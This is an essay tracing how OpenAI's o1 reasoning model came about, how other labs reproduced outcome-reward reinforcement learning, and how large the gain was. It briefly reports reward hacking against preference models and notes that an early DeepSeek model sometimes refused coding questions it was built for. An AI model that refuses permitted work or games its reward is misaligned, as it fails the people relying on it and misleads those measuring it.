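OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced o1 twenty-five months later. Neither a weak base model nor the cost of reinforcement learning explains that gap well, so the remaining question is what its researchers were doing in that time.

OpenAI has never published a history of the project. Outsiders rely on its statements, interviews its researchers gave after o1 came out, and press reports with unnamed sources. These differ a lot in reliability, so the table lists the kind of evidence behind each date.

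| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A new OpenAI researcher finds that GPT-3 does better when told to think first | Named recollection, with slides from the time |
| 2021 | Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, starts a project called GPT-Zero | Anonymous reporting |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training | OpenAI's statement |
| First half of 2023 | Sutskever's team makes a "breakthrough" | Anonymous reporting |
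| October or November 2023 | Noam Brown becomes convinced that the reasoning method works | Named recollection |
| 16 November 2023 | Sam Altman, the chief executive, mentions a recent advance in public | Altman's own statement |
| 22 November 2023 | Reuters and The Information report on a model called Q* | Anonymous reporting |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports on a project called Strawberry | Anonymous reporting |
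| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | OpenAI's statement |

### Asking GPT-3 to think

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings. In one example, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilograms, and GPT-3 had to find the total weight. It answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 and 119 kilograms and added them to get 322, the right answer. In another example, GPT-3 had to count a long list of objects. Answering directly, it gave the correct total a probability of 2%, but it reached that total when told to go through the list step by step.

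So the year before *Chain-of-Thought Prompting* appeared, people inside OpenAI knew that written reasoning helped a language model. Old slides are better evidence of this than memory alone, though Parascandolo chose which ones to show. The slides cover only prompting, not training. Parascandolo recalled that the reasoning was unreliable and that the models couldn't keep it up for long. He also thought that models had few examples to learn from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. He said the hope was that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

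Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer design these models use, gave another motive in OpenAI's recorded talk *Learning Powerful Models* (2025). Some time between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues plotted GSM8K scores against model size. The models had reached about 35%, and the curve implied that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters and more training text than the internet contains. So they looked for a way to make models more powerful without simply making them bigger.

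The forecast was badly wrong. GPT-4 later scored 92.0% on GSM8K without reasoning training, and even the higher estimates of its cost are far below what a model of that size would have cost. The mistaken forecast had still pointed Kaiser's group towards a good idea. GPT-4's success may then have made that idea look less urgent, though none of the researchers has said so.

### GPT-Zero

The hosts of Latent Space wrote that after GPT-3, Sutskever worked on a project code-named GPT-Zero, which explored giving a model more computation when it answers. They described this as unconfirmed.

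Brown, who joined OpenAI later, has talked about Sutskever's views without using the name. Brown had spent years on programs for poker and other games, where letting the program think before it moved made an enormous difference. Over a meal in late 2021, Sutskever asked him how far away human-level AI was. Brown said it was far off, because language models had no general way to reason and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard. Brown now says he was wrong.

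Brown did not know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for this purpose. When an interviewer asked why that attempt had failed, Brown disagreed that it had. He thought it had some success and produced things the later work built on, though not a reasoning model. He added that experiments became easier as models got better and faster.

Brown's account of the meal is first-hand, but he was not at OpenAI when the work was done. He says he later read internal documents in which Sutskever set out his thinking in 2021, 2022 and earlier, and that they impressed him. He clearly admires Sutskever, which may bias his account. Still, if he is even roughly right, some of OpenAI's most senior people were pursuing the idea before GPT-4 existed, with models that were probably too weak for it.

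Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and later left OpenAI for the coding company Cursor. According to the episode notes for Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning*, he similarly felt in 2022 that a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, was reachable.

### The run that beat the specialised systems

OpenAI's mathematics researchers spent the next two years on other methods. Hunter Lightman, who led the step-scoring work published in May 2023, described this period after o1's release in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said he had spent most of his about two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and that his team had built several "bespoke systems" for this. He didn't list them, but the step scorer was presumably one.

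After what he called "a bunch of fixes and changes", the team trained a model with the method that led to o1. It scored higher on their mathematics tests than anything they had built before. When the model got stuck, it would now write that something was wrong, step back and look for another path.

Lightman had waited a long time to see this and had come to doubt that he would, because a language model only predicts the next token. Cobbe and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2021. OpenAI's credits for o1 list both Lightman and Cobbe among the "foundational contributors". So some of the people best placed to try outcome rewards on long answers had a considered reason to doubt that the rewards would achieve much.

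In the same interview, Brown recalled that people at OpenAI had often discussed how to make a model backtrack or notice its mistakes. They eventually tried simply having it think for longer, "at least as a baseline" that more sophisticated methods would be expected to beat. Once it did, the model developed these abilities largely by itself. Lightman recalled that Brown kept asking throughout the project why they didn't let the model think longer, and that it improved each time they did.

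Neither man said what the fixes were, how the team rewarded the model, or how long its answers could be. The fixes may have been small, like those that other groups later made to PPO and GRPO.

Brown told Latent Space that the signs had improved gradually and that he thought he found them conclusive around October or November 2023. Lightman gave no date, but Brown said the two of them were probably convinced at about the same time.

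The base model for the first successful run is less certain. GPT-4 is the most likely one, because Kaiser named it as an example of the pre-trained models that OpenAI used to start the reasoning process. He did not say whether that run used GPT-4 itself or something smaller. The Latent Space hosts thought OpenAI also needed GPT-4o, but it came out only in May 2024, so it is a better candidate for the released o1 than for a result from autumn 2023.

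### Doubts inside the company

In the Sequoia Capital interview, the three researchers differed on whether they had always believed the project would work. Brown said that OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through early setbacks, though a lot of the research came to nothing. Lightman said he had less conviction than Brown at the start. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI about five years earlier to work on robots, said that for a long time it was not obvious to her that the project would work.

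According to Brown, many of the OpenAI researchers interested in reinforcement learning saw it as a way to learn more from limited data, because they expected to run out of good training text before they ran out of computing power. Fewer saw it as a way to put more computation into each answer. The focus on data may have slowed the discovery, since it gave researchers less reason to let a model write thousands of tokens, but Brown didn't claim this.

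The argument continued after the results arrived. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and had less computing power, most of which went to scaling up pre-training, so any large increase for reasoning had to come from another project. Brown remembers debate about whether the method would generalise and whether the company was putting too much into it. One colleague who left for a competitor before o1's release later told Brown he had thought OpenAI was exaggerating the work's importance. He changed his mind when his new co-workers saw o1 and redirected their research towards it.

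Brown tells this story from the winning side and doesn't name the colleague. But the story is a useful check on hindsight, because the colleague had seen the evidence from the inside and still wasn't persuaded.

### Q* and the letter to the board

The public first heard about the work during a crisis at the company. On 16 November 2023, Altman told a business summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room when researchers pushed "the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward". He said the latest occasion was within the previous couple of weeks, which fits Brown's date, but he did not say what the advance was. Hetzner (2023) connected the remark with Q* in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The board fired Altman on 17 November and took him back four days later, after more than 700 employees had threatened to quit.

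On 22 November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough under Sutskever. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* described the reported breakthrough as a way to train a model on computer-generated data so that it could solve problems it had never seen. The original report said that the researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had used Sutskever's work to build a model called Q*. It traced the effort to GPT-Zero, which it said was named in a nod to DeepMind's AlphaZero. A week later, The Information's *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* repeated that Q* could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before, and called the site's own reporting more circumspect than that of Reuters.

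The mathematics in these stories was at school level, which is puzzling because GPT-4 could already solve most problems at that level, and OpenAI's step scorer had done well on much harder ones. Solving basic problems could hardly have impressed anyone at OpenAI in November unless the model had learned to do it in an impressive way. It might have been a small model, or one that had improved very quickly with little data. The sources may also have garbled something they only partly understood.

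Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that before the board fired Altman, several researchers had written to it about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. It reported that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told staff about Q* and the letter.

OpenAI immediately disputed part of this. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) reported a spokesperson's statement that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. It also cited an unnamed person who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. The Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that this was one anonymous source against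 two, and that the dispute was only about the letter, so accepting either account did not require believing that the breakthrough was real.

A letter may have been written but never reached the board, in which case all three sources could have been telling the truth as they knew it. The board could also have learned about Q* without a letter, since Sutskever was a member and, by The Information's account, the work was his. These reports do not establish that Q* caused the firing. Brown became convinced within weeks of the firing, but that timing is about the only evidence for a connection.

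The claim that Q* led to o1 has better support. OpenAI's credits list Pachocki and Sidor among the leaders of the reasoning research for o1 and Sutskever among its foundational contributors, so the three people in the anonymous reports did work on the eventual model. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. OpenAI's researchers have talked freely about the name Strawberry. As far as Lightman could tell, somebody needed a code name while a person in the room was eating strawberries. When the interviewer said the name was more relatable than Q-Star, Brown moved on to another subject.

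### From a result to a product

TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that after the 2023 result, OpenAI formed a team called Agents to develop it. The reasoning team eventually grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to the notes to Nair's interview. These figures are undated, so they don't show how many people worked on o1.

Lightman said that many of the problems OpenAI solves are engineering problems, and that running new algorithms on new systems at a new scale is very hard. Brown compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which took years although everyone could see that more data and chips would help.

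Brown also described a big debate within OpenAI about whether users would be disappointed that o1 wasn't better than earlier models at everything. He said the company aimed to show where the method was heading. The MAD Podcast interviewed Jerry Tworek, who led the reasoning research, in *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), and the episode description calls o1 "a tech demo good at puzzles". OpenAI evidently released o1 before it was a broadly useful product, so polishing probably accounts for only part of the time before release.

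The length of each stage depends on whose date is right:

| Date of the first success | After GPT-4 finished training | Before o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023, from The Information's account | 5 to 10 months | 15 to 20 months |
| October or November 2023, from Brown | 14 or 15 months | 10 or 11 months |

The Information placed the breakthrough earlier in 2023, before Sutskever set up a team in July to guard against the dangers of superhuman AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brown, since the earlier event could have been one of the weaker "signs of life" that he says came first, or a different advance that fed into the method. Brown's date is the better one for when OpenAI recognized the significance of its results, because he was there and spoke under his own name. However, he was recalling it about eighteen months later and was unsure of the month.

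None of these people has said that anyone at OpenAI tried a long training run on GPT-4 with outcome rewards in 2022, so it is unclear whether an early attempt failed or nobody made one. Part of the interval was development time, since OpenAI needed ten or eleven months to get from a result that Brown found conclusive to o1-preview. At that pace, a team that had found the method on the day GPT-4 finished training would have released a reasoning model in about June or July 2023.

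## How quickly other groups reproduced the result

OpenAI took ten or eleven months to get from a result that convinced Brown to o1-preview. DeepSeek took another 130 days to publish a model that matched o1 on AIME and describe how to train one. Within two months of that, several small teams had trained their own. But some of these groups copied a stronger model's answers and never reproduced the training, so their speed is weak evidence that the method was easy to find.

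### Autumn 2024

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a university group's attempt to reproduce o1 in the first 26 days after o1's announcement. The group guessed that o1 had learned from texts that record a whole search, including mistakes. To make such texts, it explored partial solutions with tree search and a step scorer, then joined the dead ends and corrections into one long solution that ended in the right answer. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 327 of these texts scored about eight points higher on MATH-500 than the same models trained on direct solutions. The group did not claim to have matched o1, but believed it had found the most important part of o1's method.

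By 22 November the group had found a shortcut, which was to get long reasoning texts from o1. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) listed three other sources: tree search, people writing down their full thought process, and several models criticising one another. They judged o1 to be cheap and reliable. Their list did not include rewarding a base model for right answers and letting longer reasoning develop, even though OpenAI had said in September that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning.

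Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it to imitate olympiad solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to be longer, and then tens of thousands of long answers from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini 21 in the same test. Huang and colleagues claim in the paper's title to surpass o1-preview, but the margin was one question, and OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 44.6%, slightly more than 13 out of 30. They were open about copying o1 and warned that many other groups were doing it without saying so, though they did not name any.

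The Allen Institute for AI used outcome rewards in *Tulu 3*, published in November 2024. The paper introduced the name that people still use for the method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It was used in the last stage of training a chat model, after imitation and preference training. The model was rewarded for solving mathematics problems with known answers and for following instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the letter A. It improved on these tasks, but the gain was narrow and far short of o1.

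In *The State of Reasoning*, a talk from December 2024, Lambert said that his team at the institute "got a tip from a industry lab member" and so started a few months before others. He also thought the method had become practical because models were now strong enough that a small amount of reinforcement learning could add a skill without damaging their other abilities.

The first models that resembled o1 came from two Chinese companies. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview eight days later. Neither company explained at the time how it had trained its model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, slightly above the score OpenAI reported for o1-preview. Lambert called the two models "relatives" of o1 because they were much narrower. DeepSeek's model was meant for mathematics and code, but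 it sometimes refused coding questions.

He understood the method well but overestimated the scale it required. He expected other groups to need a while to catch up, since nobody else had OpenAI's infrastructure, and he believed that o1's later training had used more computing than its pre-training. DeepSeek published R1 about six weeks after the talk, and its reinforcement learning stage took about 0.3% as many FLOP as training the base model.

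### January 2025 and after

DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same week and reported 77.5% on AIME 2024. Moonshot first trained its model to imitate a small set of long solutions, which makes it closer to R1 than to R1-Zero, but like both DeepSeek models it used no tree search, step rewards or value network. The two companies therefore arrived at nearly the same simple design before either could read the other's paper.

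Smaller projects followed within days. TinyZero's team said that anyone could repeat its Countdown experiment for less than $30. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released SimpleRL, the forerunner of the sweep by Zeng and colleagues. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on about 8,000 MATH problems. Both the algorithm and the problems had been public since 2021 or earlier. SimpleRL appeared so soon after R1 that some of the work had probably begun before R1's release.

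Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started Open R1 the same month to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. It planned to train smaller models on R1's answers first and do the reinforcement learning later.

| Project | Date | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | November 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Imitation of o1 | 43% |
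| R1-Zero | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Outcome rewards | 77.9% |
| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Moonshot's own model | Some imitation, then outcome rewards | 77.5% |
| SimpleRL, first version | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome rewards | 33.3% |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had imitated R1 | Outcome rewards | 43.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Outcome rewards | 48.1% |
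| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Outcome rewards | 50% |

DeepScaleR is the easiest of these to misread. A team at Berkeley announced that it had beaten o1-preview with only 1.5 billion parameters, for about $4,500 of computing. But the team started from one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and that model already scored 28.9%. Outcome rewards added about fourteen points to a model that had learned long reasoning by copying. (The claim to have beaten o1-preview has the same weakness as the one from Shanghai, since 43.1% is also below OpenAI's figure.)

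The two projects that used Qwen2.5-32B are the clearest reproductions, because neither team gave the model examples of reasoning to imitate. Hu and colleagues released their code, settings, training data and models so others could check the result. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes scaling the recipe to a trillion parameters.

### Imitation is much easier than discovery

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning and, separately, by having it imitate R1's answers, which is usually called *distillation*. The distilled model scored higher on AIME 2024 (72.6% against 47.0%) and on LiveCodeBench, a test made of recent programming contest problems (57.2% against 40.2%).

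The difference is larger still for weaker models. In the table below, the starting scores and the first three reinforcement learning scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and everything else comes from *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Base model | AIME 2024 at the start | After reinforcement learning | After imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6% | 24.0% | 55.5% |
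| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4% | 14.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 47.0% | 72.6% |

The first three reinforcement learning runs were short, so longer ones would probably narrow the gap. They seem unlikely to close it for Llama, which learned nothing useful for AIME from rewards. The same model solved half the questions after imitating DeepSeek's 800,000 example answers, so an 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn the skill.

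Distillation also takes less computing. The 800,000 answers total about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same model ran for more than 10,000 steps, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP if each step used 512 answers of 5,000 tokens. This comparison leaves out the computing used to make R1. Distillation also avoids the slow sampling that reinforcement learning requires.

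A laboratory in 2021 had no R1 or o1 to copy, so the projects that relied on copying them can't show that the method would have worked then, however quickly they finished.

### Whether it was easy all along

The success of the remaining teams, which trained with outcome rewards alone, supports part of the claim, because it shows that the recipe was not difficult to carry out once people knew it. These teams used PPO or modest variations on GRPO, some used problems that had been public for years, and none needed a frontier laboratory's permission.

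Finding the method seems to have been harder than reproducing it. Researchers knew from 12 September 2024 that a language model could reason like o1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B a week later, and fast open software for sampling already existed, so everything needed for Hu and colleagues' run was available by late September. Yet for four months public attempts at universities mostly used search and imitation, and only a few companies with large research teams produced anything comparable to o1-preview. Small groups reproduced DeepSeek's method within weeks of its publication in January 2025, and the published explanation was the main thing that had changed.

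The speed of replication suggests that knowledge of the method was the main thing other groups lacked in late 2024. It may not have been the only thing missing in 2021 or 2022, because the replicators had much better base models than were available then. Almost all of them chose Qwen. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues applied the same method to Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, and it ended at 0.2% on AIME, although they knew everything the successful groups knew.

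Qwen2.5's advantage may have come partly from worked solutions written by GPT-4 and similar models. It is unlikely to have come from o1, which had been out for only a week when Alibaba released Qwen2.5.

Knowing that success was possible also helped the replicators, but probably less than one might expect. When DAPO's first run reached 30% on AIME, its researchers knew that DeepSeek had got 47% from the same base model, so they kept looking for faults. A team in 2022 would not have needed that encouragement, because 30% would have been astonishing then. The knowledge matters much more when a run fails outright. DeepSeek's first trials on small models failed that way, and a team with less reason for confidence might have stopped there.

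Successful attempts were also more likely to be published. A group whose model collapsed in February 2025 had little to announce, so nobody can tell what share of the attempts worked. The low reported costs can mislead too, because they did not cover full reproductions. TinyZero's $30 paid for training on a number game, and DeepScaleR's $4,500 paid for improving a model already trained to imitate R1. The full reproductions on Qwen2.5-32B were much larger, and Hu and colleagues sampled nearly 10 million answers for theirs.

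### DeepSeek's head start

The 130 days also overstate DeepSeek's speed. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper that applied reinforcement learning to competition mathematics. *Math-Shepherd*, the step-scoring project involving several DeepSeek researchers, had appeared two months before that paper.

The same people worked on the research throughout. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that outcome rewards alone make long chains of thought emerge. Wang had helped build the step scorer as first author of *Math-Shepherd*, and then helped show that DeepSeek could do without it.

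It is less clear whether DeepSeek had seen a jump in reasoning performance before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the company "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. Read literally, this means that before 12 September DeepSeek had trained the model to triple the AIME score of its chat version. But the stated purpose was to use a base model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output, which would not have been a concern before o1 existed. "Prior to the launch" more likely describes when the base model was released, so the experiments could have come later.

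Another detail suggests that DeepSeek's advance came in the autumn. After the small models failed, DeepSeek moved to larger ones, and the first it lists is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. If that was Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek used elsewhere in the paper, the trial can't have started before the model's release on 19 September. DeepSeek had its own 230-billion-parameter model from May and could have tried it earlier, but the paper gives no dates for these trials. DeepSeek may therefore have made its decisive advance within about two months of o1's announcement, using an algorithm and a team that had been in place since the start of the year. R1 came just under a year after the GRPO paper, about as long as OpenAI took to get from Brown's conviction to o1-preview.

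## Whether the method was overlooked, and what that says about undiscovered gains

DeepSeek had the algorithm and the people for most of 2024 before it got R1-Zero's result. If a company could have all the parts of the method for months without combining them, neglect may also explain some of the longer delay. The argument for neglect is that the parts were public, a few companies had good enough models and enough money, and researchers were busy with other things.

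### The case for neglect

Hardly anyone disputes that the parts of the method were public. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that the key ideas "aren't new" and that people explored them before o1 and R1 made them mainstream. A group in 2022 could have found the update rule, the checkable problems and the practice of having models write out their reasoning in published papers, but not advice on running PPO with very long answers.

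Two companies clearly had models worth trying. OpenAI had GPT-4 from August 2022, and Google had presented Minerva that June. Brown's slides for *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, show that taking the most common of many answers raised Minerva's MATH score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Minerva's most common answer was therefore correct on about half of the competition problems, so outcome rewards would have had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. Brown also notes that voting stops helping before 100 samples, which gave Google a reason to look for a better use for the computation.

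DeepMind, then a separate organisation under Google's parent company, also had relevant experience. Uesato and colleagues there trained a 70-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards in the same year. Nobody publicly combined the two projects. A host of Latent Space suggested a structural reason for Google's slowness with large language models in general. He understood from an interview with David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI around the time of GPT-2, that Google divided its computing among its researchers, so a large project required many of them to pool their shares. A long reinforcement learning run would have met the same obstacle.

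Reinforcement learning fell out of favour. In 2016 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, writes that the success of language models trained to predict text shifted attention away from reinforcement learning after its achievements in Go and chess. Ross Taylor, who led Meta's reasoning team during the development of Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the firm that LeCun's comparison accurately described the field before 2023.

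The reinforcement learning that did continue mostly used human preferences. In a post quoted in Willison (2024), written five weeks before o1, Andrej Karpathy dismissed the preference model as "just a vibe check" and said nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model "in an open domain, at scale". He thought the obstacle was the reward, because nobody can objectively say how good a summary of an article is. But mathematics had answer keys, and training on them turned out to help well beyond mathematics.

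People also had two specific reasons not to pursue outcome rewards. In his December 2024 talk, Lambert recalled a fear that reinforcement learning would wreck the conversational ability of chat models. Researchers who wanted better reasoning also had a respectable alternative in step scorers and tree search, though Lambert said the belief in these methods rested mostly on older papers and on what people expected advanced reasoning to look like.

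### What Brown meant by twenty years

At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, Noam Brown said that certain forms of reasoning AI could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach and algorithms. He said the research direction "was neglected" for various reasons. He was talking about his earlier work on programs that play games. The first version of TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived decades ago*, implied that he meant models like o1, but TechCrunch corrected it the same day.

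Brown's Stanford slides describe how an annual competition for poker programs turned into a contest among research groups to build bigger models. In 2015 his group's program at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per hundred hands. The group then made its program plan during play, and in 2017 it beat professionals. On the Latent Space podcast, Brown estimated that, across the games he had worked on, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger.

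Poker research is a fair example of neglect. For years, capable researchers made their models bigger when using the same computers differently would have helped far more. But a poker program is given the rules and can calculate how a hand might end, so unlike a language model, it needs no pre-training on text and no minimum ability before planning helps.

Brown has claimed much less about language models. He thinks reasoning could have come earlier, but not with GPT-2, and he gives no date. When a host suggested that better base models and data might be the whole explanation, Brown disagreed. He credited OpenAI with noticing early signs that the method worked and investing heavily in it.

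### The case that stopping was reasonable

Several groups tried outcome rewards before o1, and most improved their scores by a few points. On this view they were right to stop, because the method didn't work with what they had.

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, gave the clearest account of the timing in Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). A model has to earn a reward sometimes to learn. In the reinforcement learning papers of 2017, he said, scores typically stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basics of its environment, then rose sharply. A game program trained against itself avoids part of this problem because one side always wins. Language models don't have this flat stretch because pre-training has already taught them to solve some of the basic tasks. On his account, the method had to wait until someone built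 a model that could earn those first rewards.

Douglas also described why a laboratory might hold back on purpose. Patel asked why companies had spent about a million dollars on reinforcement learning and hundreds of millions on base models. Douglas compared it to launching a spaceship, where a crew that waits for better engines can overtake one that left earlier. It made sense to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run. (He was explaining decisions made after the method had begun to work, when waiting is less of a gamble.)

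Lambert's lecture gives three reasons why reinforcement learning works now:

- Training is more stable, and the software and recipes are mature enough for many groups to use.
- Base models are good enough. He says several sources suggest that this became true only with models from about 2024.
- Mathematics and code give clean rewards, which avoids the reward hacking that comes with preference models.

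The availability of clean rewards can't explain the timing, because answer keys and unit tests were already public in 2021. A capability threshold reached in 2024 fits the open models well, given what happened to Mistral-7B, but GPT-4 already had far higher scores than Mistral-7B two years before that. Stability is the most interesting of the three explanations because it would account for one group finding the idea useless and another finding it obvious a few years later. However, PPO with one changed setting was stable enough for Hu and colleagues.

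In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes that "RL finally works" after several major detours. BestHub's *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, a summary of the essay, lists the ingredients as language pre-training, scale, and treating reasoning as an action the model can take. The third needs no money or hardware, so it is the one people could have overlooked.

The small early gains also had a reasonable explanation. Setlur and Kumar, at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that when answers must be short, reinforcement learning mostly finds a successful answer and makes it more likely, then repeats this until the model's answers become short and similar. A careful prompt might have done about as well, and the resulting models often do badly on harder tests such as AIME. If this is right, researchers who saw a gain of five points on MATH and called it sharpening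 were correct about their own experiments, and were wrong only if they thought reinforcement learning would always work this way.

It is less clear how anyone could have known that the method was worth pursuing. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from reinforcement learning research: a method that beats the baseline by a few percent isn't going to work, while one that doubles the score is a real innovation. By that rule, DeepSeek's five-point gain on MATH in early 2024 was a failure, and even DeepMind's 18-point gain on GSM8K fell short. The rule is sensible, because most small gains are noise or luck, but researchers who followed it would have dropped a method that later roughly doubled DeepSeek's AIME score over its ordinary chat model.

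Taylor explains why such a rule can fail. Without enough computing, he says, nobody can tell whether a result will hold at larger scale, and the base model determines how well reinforcement learning works. He also thinks that neural networks "want to learn", so almost anything works if people push it hard enough, and the question is whether it is worth their time. This suggests that the method would have worked for a persistent team, but also that persistence alone could not show whether it was a better choice than its rivals.

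Brown said at the Nvidia conference that the leading laboratories read academic papers for a compelling case that an idea would be very effective if scaled up. The papers of 2022 and 2023 made no such case for outcome rewards. Uesato and colleagues came closest but were mostly interested in whether the reasoning was sound.

Giving up on the method was reasonable for a university group with Llama 2, but it's harder to defend for a company with GPT-4 or Minerva. "Neglect" describes Google better than OpenAI, where people had been working on the idea since 2021 but seem to have lacked a working version. Brown himself warns that the best research is "obvious in retrospect".

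### How much the method was worth

If a company did overlook the method, how much it missed out on depends on how large the gain was. About a year after o1's release, Epoch AI tried to express the improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, meaning how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

The calculation has four steps. Epoch AI collected the training compute and test scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that turns pre-training compute into a score. It then took a reasoning model's score $s$, read off the compute at which an ordinary model would reach that score, and divided by the compute $C$ that the ordinary counterpart had actually used:

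$$\text{gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 50% and, according to the curve, ten times the compute would bring it to 75%. A reasoning model built on it has a gain of 10 if it scores 75% and 100 if it scores 90%, because the S-curve flattens and each further point takes much more compute. Estimated gains at high scores are therefore very large and very uncertain.

Epoch AI's estimate for o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three tests, its estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. Anthropic's models gave a similar range, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Epoch AI thinks this gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. It considers the gain about as large as those from many earlier improvements made after pre-training,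 but more widely useful.

Training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of that growth, and a hundredfold gain would equal more than three years.

Only part of the gain comes from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and comparing the two suggests that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each multiplies effective compute by about 3. The gain in training compute was nearly free, but the estimate leaves out the higher cost of each answer. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

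Epoch AI calls its own method suspicious in several ways, and most of these doubts are serious. It had few data points, some models may have seen the test questions, and it is unclear which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Epoch AI did not attempt the calculation for DeepSeek, partly because DeepSeek-V3 had learned from an earlier reasoning model. Some of the improvement along the curve also came from better pre-training methods rather than more compute. The curve therefore overstates the effect of compute, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger. At the top of the range, the comparison is with a model nobody could build, because there isn't enough text to pre-train it on.

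The benefit is also uneven. On most of the tests for which Epoch AI had matching pairs of models, the reasoning models scored more than five points higher. But about a tenth of the tests showed no improvement, and a creative-writing test and one on guessing where a photograph was taken showed barely any. This training works best when answers are easy to check, as they tend to be on tests, so an average over tests probably overstates the benefit.

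### From one late discovery to an overhang

One could argue that if a method worth a factor of ten went unused for years, others are probably going unused now. The strength of this argument depends on the *delay*, the time between when the last thing a method needs becomes available and when the method is discovered.

Suppose that a new method of this size becomes possible every two years. As in a queue, the average number waiting to be found is the rate at which methods become possible times the average delay before they are found. That is half a method if the average delay is one year, and two methods if it is four years.

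| | Delay of one year | Delay of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods waiting, on average | 0.5 | 2 |
| Combined gain, if each is worth a factor of 10 | About 3 | 100 |
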